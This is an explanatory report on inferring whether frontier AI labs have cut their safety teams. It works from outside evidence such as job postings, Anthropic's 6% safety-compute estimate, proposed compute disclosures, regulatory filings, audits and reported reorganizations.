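# Inferring Cuts to Safety Teams at AI Labs from Outside Evidence

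## What counts as deprioritizing a safety team

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their safety teams are the staff whose main job is to prevent serious harm from the lab's own models. The labs seldom publish how large these teams are, what they cost or how much computing power they get, so outsiders who suspect that a lab has cut back on safety have to rely on job advertisements, staff profiles, research papers, resignations and press reports.

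Two people can study the same lab over the same year, and one can correctly find a cut while the other correctly finds growth, if they define a cut differently. Here, deprioritization means a fall in the people, computing power or authority that a lab gives to safety work, either in absolute terms or relative to the rest of the lab. A fall counts even if managers didn't intend it or it did no harm. For example, a lab that loses a third of its safety researchers to a rival and doesn't replace them has deprioritized safety.

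### Safety work and its disputed edge

Most safety team work falls into four areas. Alignment research looks for ways to make a model act as its developers intend. Interpretability research tries to translate the numbers inside a trained model into concepts people can understand. Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards against misuse are the filters, monitoring and account bans that stop customers from doing such things with a model already on sale. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) is part of a project in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety. The Anthropic teams it lists match the four areas fairly well: alignment science, interpretability, a "frontier red team" that tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards.

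Deprioritizing a safety team is hard to define partly because safety research overlaps with ordinary product work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, concerned better ways of using human judgments to train models. The best-known such technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, began as a safety method but also made chatbots more helpful, which is good for sales. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no clear boundary" between research on safety and research on capabilities. Excluding that one group would reduce the three labs' count from 80 safety papers to 49 without any change in the labs' work.

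A method can both prevent harm and earn money. The argument for not counting such work as safety work is that a lab would do it for profit anyway, so it isn't evidence of the lab's priorities. But under that rule, a technique would stop counting as safety work once it succeeded well enough to be profitable.

Calling a job or team "safety" does not establish that its work is safety work. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, for recommending jobs at AI labs that looked more like policy lobbying or engineering support, and for listing positions at the labs under AI safety. Even a staff count from the lab itself may not help much. The Future of Life Institute records that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has the equivalent of 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on its safety teams. But Z.ai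 includes its post-training team, which turns a raw model into a usable product, and the company preferred not to disclose the teams' missions. The count might describe anything from a substantial safety effort to a product group with some safety duties.

Some people will disagree with any definition of safety work, but a usable one lists the roles it includes and stays the same throughout the period studied. Otherwise, a lab could appear to double or halve its safety staff by renaming a department.

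### People, compute and authority

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of rules that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Measure 8.2 covers four kinds of resources for the staff who manage the gravest risks: people, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Money mostly buys people and computing power. Access to information belongs with authority, because a team that cannot examine a model before launch is in no position to object to the launch. A lab can therefore deprioritize a safety team by withdrawing people, computing power or authority.

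People are the easiest to observe. Staff have names, job titles and, very often, public profiles.

A lab can deprioritize a safety team by cutting its compute, the processing power used to train, test and run models. Much safety research consists of training models and running experiments on them, so a team of 40 that loses half its compute can run perhaps half as many experiments. Such a cut is nearly invisible from outside, and the team's web page would still list all 40 people. In 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a 20% share of compute instead of a number of hires.

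Authority is the power to delay, change or stop what the lab does, and it varies a good deal between companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 account, a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee can reverse the leadership's decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and their decision then goes to the board and to an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. xAI's published framework does not describe in detail how the company makes such decisions.

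A lab can reduce a safety team's authority without moving any staff, and a headcount would not show the change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger lines. Safety staff who could once have held their employer to such a pledge now have a weaker pledge or none.

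A lab might also do the reverse, shrinking a safety team and in the same month giving the team's head a veto over launches. So a finding about one resource, such as staff numbers, should not be treated as a finding about "safety" at that lab.

### Absolute and relative cuts

Suppose a safety team grows from 40 people to 50 while the company grows from 1,000 to 2,500. There has been no absolute cut, but the team's safety share, meaning safety resources divided by a stated total, has fallen from 4% to 2%, which is a steep relative cut. The team would have needed 100 people to keep its share at 4%.

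Whether a safety team's headcount or its share of company staff matters more depends on the team's work. If the team is working on a research problem of roughly fixed size, such as how to read a model's internal states, 50 people should get further than 40 did, however much the rest of the company has grown. If it tests every model and monitors every product, its work grows with the company, and 50 people may be less able to keep up than the original 40 were. Most labs need both kinds of work, which is a reason to report both numbers.

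The relative figure is also easier to distort, because it depends on which total is used. If all the other new employees in the example had joined sales and customer support, the number of safety researchers would have risen relative to other researchers even as their share of all staff halved. Their share of research staff is closer to what people usually mean by a lab's priorities, but it is harder to obtain. Analysts will sometimes have to use the share of all staff instead, and they should say so when they do.

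### What makes a cut quiet

Some cuts to safety teams are public from the first day, while outsiders learn of quieter ones later or not at all. In the simplest case, the team continues under the same name, but managers leave vacancies unfilled, or lend people to a product launch and don't ask for them back.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved the team some weeks earlier and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. It is unclear whether those seven should count as safety staff. Platformer says the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) instead treats the team as the successor to Superalignment, which was a technical research group. Without a definition chosen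 beforehand, an outsider could count the closure as a safety cut or leave it out entirely.

A lab may also describe a closure or a merger as integration. In July 2026 OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to a new vice president of research and safety. Chen wanted safety work "integrated with frontier-model development" so that it could shape decisions earlier. Critics replied, in The Next Web's summary, that a safety team inside the research organization has less independence and less leverage to hold up a product. The drafters of the EU Code evidently shared the worry. A signatory that wants the benefit of the Code's presumption of compliance must have an executive who monitors these risks and does not also run research or product development. (OpenAI may have given that role to someone else.)

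The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, is a harder case. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed the report, adding that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that the company called the change streamlining. OpenAI then denied having disbanded the team, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. There is no sign that staffing fell, and there is no public information about compute. The dispute is about authority, and the evidence on that is mixed. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model because of the model's hacking abilities, so somebody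 still had the authority to do that, but the company has not said who.

### Why the numbers are private, and who wants them

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, tried to break down the spending of AI companies but had enough data for only three: Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures came from press reports, and Epoch AI could not separate out the cost of staff. If outsiders can't determine a company's total payroll, they certainly can't determine the payroll of one department. Some figures on safety work are public, such as Anthropic's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026.

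Labs have commercial reasons not to publish how much compute their safety teams get. If a lab said its safety teams used 5,000 chips, and that this was 5% of its research compute, rivals could work out that it had 100,000 chips for research. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help a company attract talent and customers, so a company with that reputation has little to gain by publishing a low or falling figure. But labs whose safety teams are growing also have reason to hide their total compute from rivals, so silence is very weak evidence of a cut.

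People want these figures for different reasons. Staff are deciding whether to stay and whether to raise an alarm. Job seekers want to know if a post is really safety work and if it will still exist in a year. Funders, as Delaney and colleagues point out, risk wasting money on research that the labs would do anyway, so the split between research topics may matter more to them than the total. Journalists tend to ask about scale. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing and suggested that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

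Measure 8.2 of the EU Code calls for resources "appropriate for the systemic risks" of a company's models, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce the underlying law on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This standard depends on the risks the models pose, unlike the absolute and relative standards above. A lab could increase both the size and the share of its safety teams and still fall short if the risks from its models grew faster than the teams did.

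### Proxies, base rates and lags

A proxy is something observable that stands in for something outsiders can't observe. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis of the safety share of labs' publications, describes its measurement as accurate but its connection to the thing of interest as dubious. Every proxy in this field has that weakness to some degree. A count of papers can be correct and still be a poor guide to how many people work on safety, because a lab may keep findings to itself or a team may spend a year on tests that never become a paper.

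A base rate is how often an event happens when nothing unusual is going on. If 15% of technical staff at comparable companies leave every year, a safety team of 40 will lose about six people in a normal year. Departures are evidence of a cut only to the extent that they exceed the base rate or the lab doesn't replace the people who left, even though six farewell posts read in a row feel like an exodus.

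Lag is the time between a change inside the lab and when it appears in a signal. News of the mission alignment team took weeks to get out. A paper that appears in December may rest on staff and compute that the lab assigned in the spring, so a team can keep publishing for months after losing half its members. Papers and job postings from the same quarter can therefore reflect the lab at different times.

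Outsiders have five main signals. Job postings show which roles a lab is trying to fill. Profiles on LinkedIn and similar sites allow a rough count of current staff. Publications show what research the safety staff finished and the lab was willing to release. Departures, and the statements some people make when they leave, offer an insider's view, but from someone who had reasons to go. Leaks and reported reorganizations occasionally reveal actual figures or reporting lines, but only the part that somebody chose to pass on. The first three signals are mainly evidence about people and reveal very little about compute or authority, so outsiders depend largely on insiders to disclose those.

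### Choosing the question before the data

With five signals to check, it is easy to find a decline in at least one. Suppose that at a lab where nothing has changed, each signal has a 10% chance of dipping far enough to look like a cut. If the signals move independently, the chance that at least one dips is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real signals are not fully independent, so the actual figure will differ. An investigator who can also choose the start date, the definition of safety work, the resource and the total to divide by has dozens of comparisons to try, and at least one will probably show a decline. An investigator who hopes to clear the lab can use the same choices to look for a comparison that shows no cut.

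The remedy is to write down four choices before looking at any data: the lab, the period, the definition of safety work and the kind of cut. The kind of cut includes which resource fell and whether the fall is absolute or relative. For example, between January 1 and December 31, 2026, did the number of FTEs at this lab whose main job is alignment research, interpretability, dangerous-capability testing or misuse safeguards fall by at least a fifth as a share of all research staff? The threshold of a fifth is a judgment call, but without some threshold, the loss of one person would count as a yes. If the data prove too thin to answer the question, as they often do, the honest course is to say so, write a new question and keep the old one on the record beside it.

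## Starting from what labs disclose

Once an investigator has written down a question, the easiest next step is to check whether the lab has already answered part of it. An official figure, even a rough one, provides a baseline to compare with job postings, profiles and papers. For example, losing five safety researchers is far more significant for a team of ten than for a team of 50.

Labs rarely publish figures on safety. The most useful one so far concerns compute, which is hard to infer from the other signals.

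### Anthropic's figure for one week in July

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. Anthropic wants labs to measure how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well staff oversee AI agents, and where their compute goes. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

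Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research. It also left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse and other dangers. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative. Its rule resembles Delaney and colleagues' stricter count of papers, which leaves out research on human feedback.

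Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not measure the whole effort. Thirty people studying the internals of a finished model may use fewer chips than five people training the next one. The 6% figure therefore does not imply that 6% of Anthropic's researchers work on safety.

Anthropic evidently used a different kind of classifier, a program that assigns computing jobs to categories. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, says an outside check of the figure would need published definitions of the categories and a fresh run of the classifier on a random sample of the jobs.

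Such a check matters because small sorting errors greatly distort the reported share when one category is much larger than the other. Suppose safety work takes 6% of R&D compute, and the classifier misses a tenth of it and wrongly labels 2% of everything else as safety. The reported share would be 0.9 × 6% + 0.02 × 94%, or about 7.3%. If the true share then fell by a third, to 4%, the reported share would fall by only about a quarter, to about 5.5%.

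Press accounts differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, while IT之家 and Park report that safety took 12% of the compute within AI-driven research. The second reading is probably right, because IT之家 and Park both give the number as part of the same breakdown of safety's share.

On their reading, AI-driven research can have used at most half of Anthropic's R&D compute, because 12% of half is already 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety must have had 4% of the rest. If AI-driven research then grew to half of the total and safety's share of each part stayed the same, safety's overall share would rise from 6% to 8% without anyone at Anthropic deciding to favor safety.

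### Why one week gives no trend

Anthropic's estimate is a single figure. To find a cut, an outsider needs at least one more figure that the company has produced in the same way, and preferably many more, because a lab's compute use varies a lot over time. A large training run can occupy much of a lab's hardware for weeks. Suppose safety researchers use a constant 6 units of compute a week, out of a total of 100 for all R&D. If a big run starts and the total climbs to 150, their share drops from 6% to 4%. When the run ends and the total falls to 60, their share rises to 10%.

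Suppose the reported share has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points when priorities don't change. The gap between two single reports would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so chance could easily produce a fall from 6% to 4%. With 13 reports from each half of a year, the gap between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and chance would rarely produce the same fall. This assumes the reports vary independently. Training runs that last for months would make neighboring reports similar, so averaging would help less.

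For now, a careful record of the baseline would include the company's own estimate that safety work used about 6% of R&D compute in one week of July 2026, and the fact that this estimate excludes safety classifiers and work that also helps capabilities.

### One lab, several percentages

A later figure, from Anthropic or from a rival, will be comparable only if it divides the same things. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show how much depends on this. They want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, and to that end they designed a standard disclosure. Their example is an imaginary lab that divides its compute as follows:

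- 64% goes to capabilities R&D, meaning research with any real benefit to capabilities, even if it also helps safety.
- 4% goes to non-capabilities R&D, meaning research with minimal benefit to capabilities.
- 4% runs safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse.
- 19% serves customers.
- 2% also serves customers, but the lab uses the results to train models.
- 7% is idle, because of downtime, spare machines or new equipment that has not started work.

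The lab can truthfully publish any of the following as its safety share.

| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D (4) | All R&D (68) | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and classifiers (8) | All R&D and classifiers (72) | 11.1% |

If the lab published 8% one year and 4% the next, it might have halved its safety effort or merely changed its accounting. Anthropic's estimate belongs with the second row, because it divides by R&D compute and leaves out the classifiers. (That the imaginary lab also comes out at about 6% is no evidence about Anthropic.)

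For research, R&D compute is usually a better denominator than total compute. Suppose the imaginary lab's customer traffic doubles and the company buys chips to serve it. Its total compute rises from 100 units to 121, and safety research falls from 4% of that total to 3.3%, even though researchers have as much compute as before. Safety research's share of R&D compute stays at 5.9%.

Classifiers monitor customers' use of the models, so it makes more sense to compare their compute with the compute that serves customers, which gives 4 units to 21, or about 19%. If traffic doubled and the classifiers still had 4 units, that ratio would halve. An outsider would then have reason to ask whether the lab was checking less of its traffic or had found a way to check all of it with less compute per request.

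A slowdown in AI development would also change the R&D share. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if labs agree to slow down together, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. In Dean and Larsen's second example, of a lab that is holding back, capabilities R&D takes only 20% of compute. If non-capabilities R&D stayed at 4%, its share of R&D would rise from about 6% to about 17% with no added compute for safety. A slowdown could also reduce safety compute at a lab that wanted to run more safety experiments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary pause, which the authorities might enforce by making companies use all their compute for inference (running models they have already trained). Under the strictest version of that rule, compute for safety experiments could fall to zero.

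### What "non-capabilities" leaves in and out

Neither of Dean and Larsen's research categories is the same as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain why such a line is drawn where it is. They also want to limit the compute used to improve capabilities, and they assume that companies will relabel work to escape the limit. So they classify doubtful cases as capabilities, and think it is a lesser mistake to include harmless work than to miss work that improves capabilities. They are also willing to ignore activities that use little compute.

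Those choices make sense for slowing AI down, but they make it harder to track a safety team. Much safety research is a doubtful case, and some of it uses little compute, so the definition will tend to understate safety work. Westover and Sheffield also allow narrow product development to count as non-capabilities work, so the category may include projects unrelated to safety. An undercount doesn't distort a trend if it stays the same size, but it does if it changes with the mix of work. For example, if a safety team moved from pure interpretability to training methods that also make models more useful, its compute would no longer count as safety work, even though the team was still operating.

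Dean and Larsen's format would let outsiders correct for some of this. They suggest regular reports, for example every two weeks, that give the overall split, the method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company had picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. Because of that weighting, the fraction of these projects that are really safety work is an estimate of the fraction of non-capabilities compute that goes to safety. If six of the 30 turned out to be product work, the estimate would be about 80%, give or take 14 percentage points, and the imaginary lab's 5.9% would become roughly 4.7%.

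The reports would also state how the company converts different chips to a common unit, because the conversion can more than halve the safety teams' calculated share. Suppose a lab has 900 new chips and 100 old ones, and the safety teams have all the old ones. By a simple count of chips, safety gets 10%. If each new chip does the work of 2.5 old ones, safety gets the equivalent of 100 old chips out of 2,350, or 4.3%. A lab could therefore cut its safety teams' share just by giving all its new chips to other teams.

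To produce the figures, a company would log each computing job's owner, chip type, time and purpose, then sort the jobs using both AI and human judgment. Any lab that bills its departments for compute probably keeps some of these records already.

### From a share to an amount

An outsider can detect a relative cut from a share, but also needs the lab's total computing power to detect an absolute one. Labs keep that total private, but outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) use for R&D and for inference. The estimates cover what each developer uses rather than what it owns, since some mainly rent. Multiplying Anthropic's 6% by such an estimate gives an amount of safety compute, as long as both numbers refer to about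 the same date and to R&D only.

The result carries the errors of both figures. If the R&D total could be a quarter higher or lower, so could the result. Comparisons over time may be somewhat more reliable, because an error cancels in the ratio if the estimates are too high by the same proportion in both years. An analyst who takes the total from a press leak in one year and from Epoch AI in the next can't count on the error cancelling.

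### Company reports, filings and silence

Two other Anthropic documents seem likely places to find figures on safety staff or spending. In its first Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assesses its progress toward its charter under five headings, beginning with "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, promises an honest accounting and gives many numbers, including the 33,000 serious software flaws that security specialists found with the company's model Claude. Such numbers measure results, and a lab can produce better results with a smaller safety team, particularly when AI does more of the work. Still, Anthropic intends to publish the report every year. If one edition gives a figure for safety resources and the next drops it, the omission would deserve much more attention than if the company had never given one.

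Anthropic also filed an S-1, the registration statement a US company submits before selling shares to the public, in the last week of October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, notes that many of the numbers were still blank, including the share price. Companies must report total research and development expense and describe their workforce in an S-1, but they don't have to say how much of either goes to safety. The filing is therefore mainly useful for totals against which to compare safety figures from other sources. If Anthropic volunteered a safety figure there, it would deserve more trust than the same figure in a blog post, because investors can sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement.

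OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not seem to have published a share comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% to Superalignment cannot serve as a baseline, because it states only what the team was supposed to get. The closest thing to a common questionnaire is the Future of Life Institute's survey for its AI Safety Index, in which Z.ai, for example, reported 20 to 30 staff. Such an answer is usable if the company defines the teams and gives the same definition next time. An analyst should record a missing answer as blank rather than as zero.

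Anthropic's 6% is probably too high for some of the labs that disclose nothing, since a company with a respectable number has more reason to publish it. But Anthropic's strict definition lowers its number, and a rival with a looser one might honestly report more. As a starting guess for another lab, a range of 1% to 10% of R&D compute is easier to defend than any single figure.

### What the law brings into view

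US rules on frontier AI mostly concern risks and procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to publish the headcount, budget or compute of their safety teams. Dean and Larsen would initially put their compute disclosure into the SB 53 framework because they want penalties for misreporting, and California can fine a developer for materially false statements about following its framework. They would later move the disclosure somewhere with heavier liability, such as financial disclosures.

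New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. That deadline may help outsiders learn of failures sooner. Staff cuts can lead to failures, but well-staffed teams have failures too, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of staffing.

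Illinois has gone further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits reveal about resources will depend largely on what the companies have promised. If a lab promises in its framework to keep at least 40 people on dangerous-capability testing, an auditor can count them. If it promises "appropriate resources", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate, and the public may learn only that the company passed.

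Even an auditor with full access may be unable to publish much of what it sees. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, had deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the aim was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A lab would probably want to remove exact compute figures for the same reason.

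METR could, however, freely publish its broadest conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. So outsiders could ask auditors only whether the safety share of R&D compute, under a fixed definition, has fallen by more than a fifth since the last audit. A yes or no would reveal very little to rivals and would be more useful to outsiders than most of what they have now. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk staff, and to have them monitor measures such as the compute split, so they could answer this question.

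The nearest deadlines come from the White House. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and having a safety team is an easy requirement for companies that have had one for years. The commitments may also make the evidence harder to interpret, because a company can form a safety team by hiring people, moving them from other work, or renaming a group that already did the job, and all three look like growth from outside. Saving these companies' team pages, job listings and staff counts before the end of December, while the old names are still in use, would provide a clean baseline.

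## Reading job postings

Job listings disappear sooner than most other evidence an outsider might save. Hotfix, a job site, tracked 13,434 tech jobs posted between late February and late April 2026. Only a third were still up after 60 days, and an eighth after 90. Checking a lab's careers page once a quarter will miss many roles, so it is better to save the page every week.

Job postings are worth tracking because they can give early warning of a cut. Managers who decide to let a safety team shrink can stop advertising jobs immediately, but the team may take a year to get noticeably smaller.

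### Collecting and sorting the listings

Anthropic and Google DeepMind run their job boards on Greenhouse's software, and OpenAI uses Ashby's. Both vendors offer a public feed of each client's current listings, which is easier to save than the web page. Greenhouse's *Job Board API* describes a feed that can include each job's full description, department and date of first publication. The feed described in Ashby's *Job Postings API* covers much the same information and also names the team. An investigator should keep the full text, because titles alone aren't enough to re-sort old listings under a new definition of safety work.

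For earlier dates, the main source is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. It saves pages at irregular intervals, and its copies of careers pages that load listings with a script may be empty. An empty copy is missing data and should not count as a month without vacancies. Copies of the job board or of single listings sometimes fill the gap. Because hiring is seasonal, it is safest to compare postings from the same month in different years.

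The next step is to remove duplicates. Employers often post one software job in several cities, which distorts even very large datasets. In LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity*, the economist Marissa Hashizume compared about 11.5 million expired US postings with the job changes that workers reported in 2025. Most occupations had similar shares of both, but computer and mathematical jobs were 7% of postings and only 4% of job changes, which the paper attributes largely to remote work and advertising in many places at once. Greenhouse's feed has separate numbers for each post and the underlying job, so posts with the same job number advertise a single job. For archived pages without these numbers, an investigator has to match the descriptions.

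Job titles are a poor guide to what a job involves. Work Shift, a news site about work and training, describes a test of four programs that assign official occupation codes to job titles. At the most detailed level, the programs chose the right code only 30% to 49% of the time. AI labs make this harder by using vague titles. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team thinks of its openings as "member of technical staff", a title that would fit almost any engineer.

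Searching the descriptions for the word "safety" is also unreliable. Anthropic's listings include standard passages about making AI safe and beneficial, and a warning about recruitment scams that begins "Your safety matters to us," so a keyword search could easily count an accounting job as a safety research job. The investigator should delete the standard text, read the remaining duties and mark each role as safety, not safety or doubtful, using the definition chosen at the start. An AI model can do the first pass if a person checks a sample. Trust and safety jobs will often be doubtful, because some concern dangerous misuse of models and others concern spam or fraud.

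For each date, the record should show the number of safety roles, research roles and total roles, with and without the doubtful cases.

### What existing counts show

In an Epoch AI study, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analyzed the open roles at leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, in early March 2026. They sorted the roles by function and read the descriptions for clues about strategy. Over a year, sales and related ("go-to-market") jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical staff who help customers use AI. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but without figures for the year before, these shares don't show whether research hiring had fallen.

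Denain and Hutcheson did not measure safety roles, but their caveats would apply to any count of those roles. Open roles show whom a company is looking for, so a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or have no members yet. A single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none.

A few people have tried to count safety roles, though less carefully. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous website, sorted 3,156 listings from 25 companies in May 2026. For Anthropic, it shows 18 roles in "Safety & Alignment", 48 in "Trust & Safety" and 25 in "Legal & Compliance". It groups these 91 roles as 21% of Anthropic's hiring, which implies about 430 listings in all. Safety's share of Anthropic's listings was therefore about 4% counting only "Safety & Alignment", 15% including "Trust & Safety", and 21% including "Legal & Compliance" as well.

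The site's figures for sales jobs as a share of listings at Anthropic and OpenAI are within about a percentage point of Epoch AI's, so it probably collected the listings properly. This does little to support its safety categories, because sales jobs are much easier to recognize than alignment jobs. The site also says the labs need the trust and safety roles in order to sell to large companies and governments, but a count of listings can't show why a lab is hiring.

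*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter post, sorts the listings of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI differently. Its safety category combines AI safety with ordinary security engineering, while its research category includes alignment and interpretability. The author found no listings for OpenAI's alignment team and only seven research listings for the company's ten named research teams. The author suggested that the teams might have been full, that OpenAI might have been hiring privately, or that it might have turned from research to products. The author leaned toward the last explanation because OpenAI also had 31 openings in product engineering. But a company with full research teams and a growing product business would have had those openings too.

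The closest thing to trend data for individual labs comes from 80,000 Hours, whose job board selects roles that could help reduce the largest risks from AI. In early 2025, its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind, but gave no numbers for either lab. The charity acknowledged that deciding which roles to include was difficult and that it had become better at finding jobs, both of which could affect its trends. The fall at OpenAI could reflect stricter selection, but not better searching, which would tend to raise the count at every lab.

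### When the share falls and hiring rises

Growth in sales hiring can make safety hiring look as if it is shrinking. If a lab advertises 20 safety roles among 400 postings, and a year later advertises 24 among 800 because it has added sales roles, safety's share of postings falls by 40%, from 5% to 3%, even though the lab is trying to hire more safety staff than before.

Epoch AI's figures make it possible to estimate how much of such a fall comes from the growing share of sales roles. At Anthropic, roles outside go-to-market fell from 83% to 69% of the total. A category whose share of those other roles stayed the same would therefore have lost about a sixth of its share of the total. At OpenAI, it would have lost about an eighth.

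If the imaginary lab had the same mix as Anthropic, it would have had 332 roles outside sales in the first year and 552 in the second. Safety's share of those would have fallen from 6% to 4.3%. Sales hiring would therefore account for some of the drop, but safety would also have shrunk relative to research, engineering and the other roles combined. Whether that counts as a relative cut depends on which total the investigator chose in advance for calculating safety's share.

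The rise from 20 to 24 could also be chance. If safety roles open and close independently, a count that averages 20 will often be four or five higher or lower at random. A fall from 20 to 16 is therefore almost no evidence of cuts. A fall from 20 to 8 is much harder to attribute to chance, although counts vary more than this model implies when roles open in batches.

### Why listings and hires differ

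One listing can cover many hires. Greenhouse's *Create job* explains that a single job in its system can have up to 200 openings. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah were recruiting for multiple roles at Google DeepMind through one listing for the United States and one for the United Kingdom. The anonymous count from May included six safety and alignment roles at Google DeepMind and 18 at Anthropic, but readers can't tell from those numbers which lab planned to hire more safety researchers.

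Other listings don't correspond to a current opening. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, the company told applicants that it had filled the team's headcount for 2025 and was leaving the form open because it expected to grow later. An investigator who counted that listing would have recorded a vacancy on a full team, and then a decline if Anthropic had taken it down. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* was also posted without an open manager position on the team, although the company was actively hiring researchers and engineers. Greenhouse leaves the job number blank for general "prospect" posts, which makes some standing listings easy to exclude from a count. A lab may set up others as ordinary jobs, so investigators still need to read the listings.

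Some employers advertise jobs they don't intend to fill soon, or at all. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) cites internal Greenhouse data in which these "ghost jobs" make up 18% to 22% of postings in a typical quarter. Companies may post them to collect applicants for later or to look as if they are growing. Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, reached a similar figure, up to 21%, from about 269,000 of job seekers' interview reviews. Ng used a language model to label reviews that suggested no real vacancy, then trained a smaller model to classify the rest. These labels are guesses, because a reviewer seldom knows why an employer didn't hire anyone. Still, Ng found ghost jobs to be more common in specialized industries and larger firms, and frontier labs fit both descriptions.

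If a fifth of a lab's listings were always ghost jobs, they would inflate the count of openings without distorting the trend. But if the lab then removed them, it could seem to have cut a fifth of its safety openings overnight. Ghost jobs can also hide a cut, because a lab that has frozen safety hiring may leave the old listings online.

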